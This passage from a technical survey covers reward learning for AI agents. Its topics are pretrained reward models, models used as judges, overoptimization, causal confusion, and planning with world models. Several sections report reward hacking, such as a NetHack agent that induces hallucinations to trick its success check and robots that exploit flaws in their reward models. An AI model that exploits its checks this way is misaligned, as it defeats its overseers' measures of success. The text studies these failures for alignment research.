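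Developers can reduce the number of dangerous trials by asking people about imagined behaviour before the agent acts, or by getting labels from language or vision-language models that already contain human knowledge. For a physical robot, asking about imagined behaviour requires a model of the world accurate enough to predict the damage.

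## Putting human knowledge into the reward instead of the policy

An agent with no human behaviour to imitate can still learn from a reward that draws on what people have written and filmed. Chatbot developers put human knowledge into the reward by building the reward model on a pretrained language model. For agents that start from random weights, researchers have replaced the human labeler with a pretrained model that evaluates the agent's behaviour from text or images.

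### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

Ziegler and colleagues made their reward model by adding a layer to GPT-2 that turned the network's last 1,280 values into a score. For each style task, people made 5,000 choices among four continuations. Each choice carries at most 2 bits, so the labels for a task carried at most 10,000 bits, equivalent to 1,250 characters of plain text. This is far too little to define cheerfulness for every English sentence. But GPT-2 had already learned much of the difference between cheerful and gloomy text, so the labels mostly had to pick out that difference as the one to reward. Chatbot reward models depend on pretraining in the same way for concepts such as politeness and danger.

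Transfer between languages is more direct evidence. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to fine-tune models in others. People preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in up to just over 70% of cases, and a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) also reports higher average scores for reward models trained on English preferences than for those trained in the target language. The preference labels did not teach these models how the languages correspond, so the models must have learned it in pretraining.

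The choice of pretrained model also affects the reward model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 language models into reward models using the same preference data. Replacing a Llama 3 model, the usual choice, with the best model of similar size improved accuracy by 3% to 14%. Supervised fine-tuning before reward training also made a difference. A reward model built from the purely pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on safety comparisons, while one built from a supervised fine-tuned version scored 84.9%.

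Larger models usually make better reward models, but the gains are gradual. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted this formula to comparisons of helpfulness, for a model with P parameters and D comparisons:

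accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

Here, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model, the reverse of the earlier result. The benefit of a larger model also depends on the kind of judgement. In *WorldPM* (2025), which used 15 million preferences from public forums, larger models were better at detecting deceptive answers and judging factual ones, but not at predicting subjective preferences.

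Reward models also inherit values from pretraining that nobody chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. When the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then models based on Qwen still differed from both others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related bias. Reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

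### A language model as the judge in NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to train an agent for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The language model did not play the game and was not shown the screen. NetHack displays short messages, such as "The door opens", on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers gave Llama 2 70B the messages from 500,000 pairs of screens, taken from another agent's games. For each pair, the model summarised its knowledge of NetHack, analysed the two messages, and chose the better one or neither.

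A small network then learned to predict these choices from the text of the messages, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers set scores below the median to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that episode. Without this division, the method failed because the agent kept trying to use armour and weapons in an endless loop. Llama's choices favoured trying them out, as a good player would, but the agent's controls did not allow it to use them.

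The agent trained only on this learned reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the game score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further. The learned reward probably helped because it favoured events that usually come before progress, such as opening a door, so the agent got useful feedback earlier. Agents rewarded only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon never got there, while agents with the learned reward often did.

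Llama's instructions included a hint to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. The method performed well without the hint, though better with it. The recordings could also have helped, since they came from an agent trained on the game score. But performance barely fell when the researchers removed every episode that scored above 700, so the method did not depend on recordings of especially good play.

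Combining the rewards also produced an unintended strategy. In one task, the agent earned a reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, the agent completed the task about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached another monster without attacking and waited until the hallucination made the monster look like the Oracle. The success check counted this as finding the Oracle.

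An agent trained only on the task reward did not discover this trick. Training on the learned reward gave the agent the survival and fighting skills that let it exploit the flaw in the success check. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward alone led to acceptable behaviour. When the prompt for Llama was worded slightly differently, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle.

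### Judging images of a robot's work

Robots do not produce text messages as NetHack does, but a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can judge images instead. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) started both the policy and the reward model from random weights and trained them with PEBBLE's algorithm. At regular intervals, a program sent Google's Gemini-Pro pairs of images sampled from the agent's experience, along with a one-sentence goal, such as minimising the distance between a cube and a hole. Gemini described how well each image met the goal, then chose the better one or reported no clear difference. They trained the reward model on those choices.

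The method matched or beat training on perfect synthetic preferences in six of seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. The exception was folding a cloth, for which the researchers had to replace Gemini with GPT-4V. In the cube task, the method did better than training on the synthetic preferences, perhaps because the hand-written reward used to generate those preferences also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task did not require.

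Asking the vision-language model to compare two images worked better than asking it for a score from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, most scores were 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. The vision-language model's comparisons were often wrong or undecided when the two images showed similar progress, and became more accurate as the difference grew. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) later returned to absolute ratings and reported better results with them, including on a real robot.

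A language model can also write the reward function as a program that engineers can read and edit, as in Eureka, a method from 2023. However, Wang and colleagues point out that these methods usually need the simulator's code and exact measurements of the scene, which are hard to get for something like a folded cloth.

### General-purpose robot reward models

The methods above train a new reward model for each task. Since late 2025, researchers have built single models that score many robots on many tasks from a video and an instruction. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 35 million samples. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to estimate progress and to pick the better of two recordings. The comparisons need no human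 labels, because a program pairs successes with failures, or plays part of a successful recording backwards to imitate lost progress. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative in each application.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such judgements in *RoboReward*. They had 22 models rate 2,831 robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) and compared the results with ratings that people had checked. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points. GPT-5 was off by 0.811 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robotics, by 0.906. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across groups of videos, so a good average does not guarantee good ratings for a particular robot. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

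The researchers then used the ratings to train a real robot arm. The table gives its success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward produced much of the improvement that a person's judgements did. But the policy had already learned from demonstrations, so this experiment does not show that the reward could train a robot from random weights.

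Average accuracy can also hide a specific error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, little better than chance, when the arm had failed by opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was much higher because in about 83% of failures the arm opened neither drawer far enough to count.

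Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. With a correct reward from the simulator, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum explains the difference. Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts well above the starting policy's average, so reweighting by reward made them more common along with the successes. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer openings from 8% to 24% of attempts. Training with RoboReward 8B caused a similar increase in simulation.

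*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language models can give the same robot recording contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which an agent trained only on a vision-language model's rewards exploited the model's false positives and never completed the task.

### Human goals without human methods

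Human knowledge in the reward helps specify what the agent should achieve, but it doesn't make the agent's methods human-like. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by going around a vase or by knocking it over, and the reward depends only on whether the cup arrives and how quickly. Going around earns 1, and knocking the vase over earns 1.1 because it is faster. With β at 0.05 and a uniformly random reference policy, the optimal policy knocks over the vase exp(0.1/0.05) = 7.4 times as often as it goes around. If the reference were a human-like policy that went around 1,000 times as often as it knocked the vase over, the optimal policy would still go around 135 times as often, even if nobody had thought of the vase when designing the reward.

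A reward model can also discourage bad methods, but only if it can detect them. In NetHack, the player has a pet, and killing it increases the game score. An agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. With the reward learned from Llama's choices, the figure fell to 33.4%, although it varied widely between runs. Human knowledge in the reward therefore affected the agent's methods here, even though Llama's instructions never mentioned pets. But when the researchers changed the instructions to favour combat, the learned reward began to encourage attacking the pet.

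RL-VLM-F removed the robot from the images in three of its tasks, including the drawer task, so that Gemini would focus on the object. This made the judgements easier, but the reward could no longer distinguish a gentle movement from a violent one unless the object ended up looking different.

A human-imitation prior is a policy, so the agents in *Motif* and *RL-VLM-F* do not have one. They still depend heavily on human data, and the line between reward and policy is less sharp than it looks. The KL-penalised objective can be rewritten as

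average of [r(y) + β ln π_ref(y)] + β × H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. A KL penalty toward a human-like policy is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward for doing what that policy considers likely. Designers could put the whole human-imitation prior into the reward this way, and the optimal policy would be the same.

The pretrained models, Llama and Gemini, judged which result was better, not how likely a person would be to act that way. To add an estimate of that likelihood for a robot arm, designers would need to train a model on demonstrations of people moving such an arm. Even then, an agent that started from random weights would begin with random actions, including harmful ones.

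## How learned reward models fail when the agent leaves their training data

A reward model learns from comparisons of one collection of behaviour, and the agent then trains to maximise the model's score. The highest scores may go to behaviour that was rare or absent in those comparisons, so nothing corrected the model's mistakes about it. The risk is greatest for an agent that starts from random weights, because its behaviour changes most during training.

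### A reward model that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a reference policy gives ordinary responses 99.5% of the time. Their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The other 0.5% are trick responses, which look like answers but have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores them 2. If we draw pairs of responses at random, about 1% of pairs contain one trick response, and the reward model ranks only those pairs wrongly, so its accuracy on comparisons is about 99%.

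The formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives these results:

| β | Trick responses | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.5% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 1.75 | 0.17 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.3 |

True reward rises slightly and then collapses, while proxy reward keeps rising. Testing the reward model on new pairs from the reference policy would not reveal the problem, because it is still 99% accurate on them.

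Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. In this example, the reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.005 × 2 = 0.01, but the regret at β = 0.1 is almost 1, the largest possible value. The trained policy makes trick responses about 200 times as likely as the reference policy does, which raises the average error from 0.01 to about 2.

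A KL penalty reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. At β = 0.5, the policy in the table is better than the reference. If the reward model gave trick responses a 4 instead of a 2, its accuracy on comparisons would still be 99%, but the policy at the same β would produce trick responses 82% of the time. Choosing a safe β therefore requires knowing more about the reward model's errors than its accuracy shows.

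A reward model guarantees low regret if its error is low on every response. If no score is wrong by more than δ, the policy that maximises the score has a regret of at most 2δ, because the model can underrate the best response by δ and overrate the chosen one by δ. A low average error can rule out large individual errors only when the data cover every response. Even then, with a million equally likely responses, the average error would have to be below one millionth to rule out a single error of 1.

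Limiting how much more likely any response can become also helps. In this example, best-of-4 sampling would return a trick response only 2% of the time, and the true reward would be 0.78.

### Overoptimization curves

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because they have to judge new samples at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's responses.

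With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures the early gain and b measures how quickly errors overtake it. By these formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where the gold score peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

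Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they were safer to optimise against. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

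Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. They reach this conclusion because random noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy but would never fall.

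They also found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

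Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model, and that correcting for length didn't eliminate the problem. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

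The 2022 study left open how far a given number of labels allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. A Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

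√(the smaller of ln M and K)

This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It suggests a KL budget of about ln M for M comparisons, adjusted downward for how little the comparisons for one prompt reveal about others. Without that adjustment, the budget is 10.3 nats for 30,000 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. Ten times as many labels would then increase the achievable gain by only about 11%.

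This rule implies that an agent with a uniformly random reference policy needs an impractical number of comparisons, because the theory of Aouad and colleagues treats the reward of each response as independent of all the others. The earlier robot that always follows one fixed sequence of actions is 230 nats from random behaviour, and ln M reaches 230 only at 10¹⁰⁰ comparisons. In practice, similar robot movements usually have similar rewards, which is how Christiano and colleagues could train walking robots with 700 labels. An agent that starts from random weights depends on the reward model to generalise correctly across similar behaviours.

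Removing the reference policy also makes the results of language model training less predictable. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable. With the entropy bonus, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models moved steadily away from their starting policies without collapsing immediately, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KL divergences.

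### Heavy-tailed errors

A few enormous errors in a reward model can be more dangerous than many moderate ones. A distribution has a heavy tail if P(X > t) shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, meaning that exp(s × t) × P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive s. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

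The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. For large t, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table compares two distributions when c is 10, and the average score rises by at least 10 in both.

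| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if P(X > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(X > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the second row, the policy behaves like the reference in all but one of 100,000 episodes. If those extreme scores are errors and the true reward has no heavy tail, the average true reward barely changes. The KL penalty is close to zero, so it can't prevent the policy from getting those scores.

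The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. It also stops applying if the designers cap the scores, because a response that appears once in 100,000 episodes can then add only a little to the average. However, a cap causes a different problem when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if the cap scored it the same as a moderate one.

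If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

The researchers tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling, to see which case applies in practice. Starling's scores for text from a Llama chat model looked light-tailed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify, and those scores matter more for an agent whose reference policy is random. A search for high-scoring strings also found no way to raise the reward with little KL divergence. Producing the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.026 and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

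Since real reward models can be overoptimized, their errors are probably not independent of quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within 1 of the average. These errors average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go mostly to average responses with large positive errors, and in the limit of strong selection, selecting for score cannot raise true quality by more than 1.

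### Causal confusion

Reward models can also learn a feature that accompanies success in the training data without causing it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied this in simulated robots. They recorded 324 episodes from an expert controller with varying numbers of random actions mixed in. A program then compared every pair of episodes using the true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one controller on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

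| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are equal in front of the face, but with signed distance the reward model gives even higher scores to moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast spinning was slightly associated with success in the recordings, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

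Reinforcement learning worked as intended in these experiments, since the feeding reward model gave the bad controller an average reward of 277 and the good one 124. The problem therefore differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates goal misgeneralisation with a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent learns to run right instead of collecting coins.

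Higher test accuracy did not reliably produce better behaviour. With noisy preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse controllers than others with 98.5%. Larger reward networks did not consistently help. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching task but not the feeding task, because the misleading input in feeding was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needed.

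Missing information caused similar failures. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4%. A controller trained on the true reward also could not observe the food but succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward.

Performance on the scratching task improved dramatically when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input recording whether the robot had scratched the itch. A pretrained vision model might supply concepts like this one. Designers of a reward model that starts from random weights would have to anticipate these concepts or collect data that teaches them.

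### Fresh labels as the agent changes

The most direct remedy is to collect labels on the agent's new behaviour, which corrected the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If people retrain the reward model k times at equal distances, the gold score becomes

d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

With four rounds, the peak moves to four times the distance, or 16 times the KL divergence, and the largest gain is four times as high. This assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The paper does not test these assumptions, and it predicts that the formula will fail when the rounds become very short.

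Repeated labelling did not fix the controllers that Tien and colleagues trained. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten new recordings from the latest controller, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the controller. The reward model still had low test error, and the controller still performed badly. The labels came from the true reward, so labelling errors cannot explain the failure. The reward model may have had trouble unlearning the wrong feature once it had learned it.

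Collecting fresh labels requires people who can recognise the fault and enough time to correct it before the agent does damage, but it does not require a reference policy, human-like or otherwise.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Designers can also train several reward models and trust them less where they disagree. One method uses the lowest score, and another subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

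cautious reward = average score − w × standard deviation of the scores

With w = 1, scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 give a cautious reward of 0.12, which is the mean minus the standard deviation. RUNE adds the standard deviation instead, giving 0.68. The two methods conflict most for an agent that starts from random weights, since almost everything useful is unfamiliar to it at first. A strong penalty for uncertainty could keep it close to its first random movements. One solution is to explore with a bonus in a simulator and apply the penalty before the agent acts in the real world.

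Averaging five reward networks removed the failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, where the networks made different mistakes. Ensembles help much less when the networks share a mistake. If five networks each have a 10% chance of overrating some action, and their errors are independent, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. If they all learn the same misleading feature, the chance that all five overrate it is still 10%. Five networks trained on the feeding recordings could easily all learn to favour the space behind the head.

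In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested an ensemble in a language model experiment, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy. This is one test of one kind of ensemble, but it suggests that checking for disagreement among an ensemble's members misses many errors when used alone.

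Pessimism doesn't need a human-like reference, but it does need data that cover some good behaviour. Aouad and colleagues review earlier theory showing that, with suitable data coverage, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting reward fails. If the data contain only poor actions and every unfamiliar action gets a low score, the agent can only choose among poor actions.

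### Measuring distance by the situations an agent reaches

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the actions of two policies in the same situation. In a physical environment, small differences in action can add up to a very different situation. Suppose the reference policy gives a patient one unit of a drug with probability 50% at each step, and a new policy lowers this to 45%. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the new policy has given 500 fewer units on average, which is ten standard deviations below the reference policy's average total. If nothing corrects the shortfall, the patient is in a condition that the reference policy would almost never cause.

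Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that a penalty on the average difference in actions cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. For every penalty in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared divergence, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. Their example uses episodes long enough for a tiny change in action to have a large effect. The theorem does not apply to a single response to a prompt, where comparing policies by their actions is equivalent to comparing them by how often they visit each state and take each action there.

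They therefore measure how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action, a distribution called the occupancy measure. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r in the situations and actions that the reference visits. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. At χ² = 1, the proxy gain can be at most 1. The inequality then guarantees a true gain of up to 0.63 when r is 0.9, but only 0.21 when r is 0.4. It guarantees nothing about a policy that visits places the reference never visits.

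Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this divergence by training a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference's, and they keep training it as the agent changes. They tested the penalty in five environments whose proxy rewards were known to be exploitable. In one, a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed. A car trained only on that stopped on the on-ramp and blocked everyone behind it so that highway traffic could move freely.

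The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
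| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The advantage was largest in insulin dosing, where small changes in dose accumulate. For the language model, the last column differs from the KL column only in the type of divergence, and the results are similar. However, one of the five KL-penalised runs won only 12% of comparisons with the reference, while all five chi-squared runs won at least 52%. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which designers would not normally have.

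Liu and colleagues extend the method by training against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This produces a similar penalty and performs better in the worst case across their environments. They also found that the original method undertrained its distinguishing network, so policies still visited some states that the reference policy avoided. The network must also keep learning, because when Tien and colleagues used a frozen one to penalise distance from the reward model's training data, the controller learned to exploit it too, and performance got worse.

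None of these methods requires a human-like reference. The insulin policy's reference imitated an engineered controller, and the tomato policy's reference was an artificial agent trained on the true reward, with some random actions added. But each reference behaved reasonably well, and in the traffic, pandemic and insulin experiments, the new policy also started from its reference.

A random policy would be a much weaker reference. If a robot moving at random spends one step in a million walking, a policy that always walks has a chi-squared divergence of about a million from the random one. The guarantee would then depend on how well the proxy matches the true reward during walking, and the designers could not check that until some other method had taught the robot to walk.

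## Planning with a learned reward inside a learned world model

An agent that starts from random weights can make some of its mistakes in a learned world model instead of the real world. The world model predicts the results of the agent's actions, and people can judge those results before the agent acts. But the agent then depends on both the world model and the reward model learned from those judgments, and a search for high scores can exploit errors in both.

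### The planning loop

At each decision, a planning agent goes through these steps:

1. An encoder network turns the current image or other observation into a list of numbers that describes the situation.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts what would follow each one.
3. The reward model scores the predicted situations, and the planner adds up the scores for each sequence.
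4. The agent carries out the first part of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

Engineers call this model predictive control. New observations can improve the world model, and people's judgements of new behaviour can improve the reward model. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the world model after every action, before planning the next one.

This kind of agent needs no policy network because it chooses its actions by searching. Dreamer instead uses its world model to train a policy on imagined episodes, and then acts without searching. A trained policy acts quickly, but it must be retrained whenever people correct the reward model, while a planner uses the new scores in its next decision. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, recommends model predictive control over reinforcement learning for most purposes.

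*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner for a robot arm. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of an arm that people operated by remote control. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to a photo of the goal in the encoder's representation. The system has no reward model. The table compares it with Octo, a robot policy trained by imitation and fine-tuned on the same collection of recordings. Each figure covers 20 attempts in two laboratories.

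| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Planning without a human-imitation policy therefore worked better than imitation here. However, the researchers supplied photos of two intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks and tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one. Each action took 16 seconds to plan. A goal photo shows where the cup should end up but not how the arm should get there, so, like a reward that ignores a broken vase, it doesn't account for damage along the way.

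### Why a longer search finds more errors

Suppose a planner compares many plans that are in fact equally good. Each estimate contains one random error from the reward model and another from the world model. If these are independent, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_w, the total error has standard deviation

σ = √(σ_r² + σ_w²)

The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which here is simply the plan with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's average overestimate depends on how many plans the planner compares:

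| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

With σ_r = 3 and σ_w = 4, the combined σ is 5, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans seems about 16 points better than it is. A perfect reward model would only reduce this error to 13 points, because the world model's errors would remain.

Random errors of this kind make the agent overconfident, but they don't make its choice worse than average. As with reward models, real harm comes from bad plans that score very highly. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad but scores above all others. A search of 100 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, a search of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a search of 100,000 is almost certain to include one.

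Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that common planners get worse with more search. They tested the cross-entropy method, which *V-JEPA 2* also uses. This method samples random action sequences, keeps the best ones, samples new sequences around those, and repeats. In a simulated task called Wall, the agent had to go through a door into another room. The researchers carried out the current plan after each round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the world model's predicted results kept improving.

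The planner scored each plan by how close its predicted outcome was to a goal image, and the researchers scored the real outcome the same way. No reward model was involved, so the gap between prediction and result came from the world model. The researchers tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

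Measures of how unfamiliar the predicted future looked could not reliably identify the failing plans, because the search had already selected for predictions that looked like success. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one failing plan were as close to the training data as real images were.

A check on the actions worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the total movement between two successive predicted situations. The planner then penalised plans whose actions did not add up to that movement. Success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on any task. The original problem arose partly because position labels in Wall's training data disagreed with the images. A world model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82% success.

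This check can detect only errors in the world model. If a plan really would lead to a situation that the reward model overrates, the plan passes because its actions match its predictions.

Prediction errors also build up over time. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best one, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Frequent replanning helps because each new observation replaces a prediction, but it can't undo damage already done, such as a broken vase. Planning fewer steps ahead reduces the error but misses later consequences.

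### A planner with the same formula as RLHF

Another common planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), minimises

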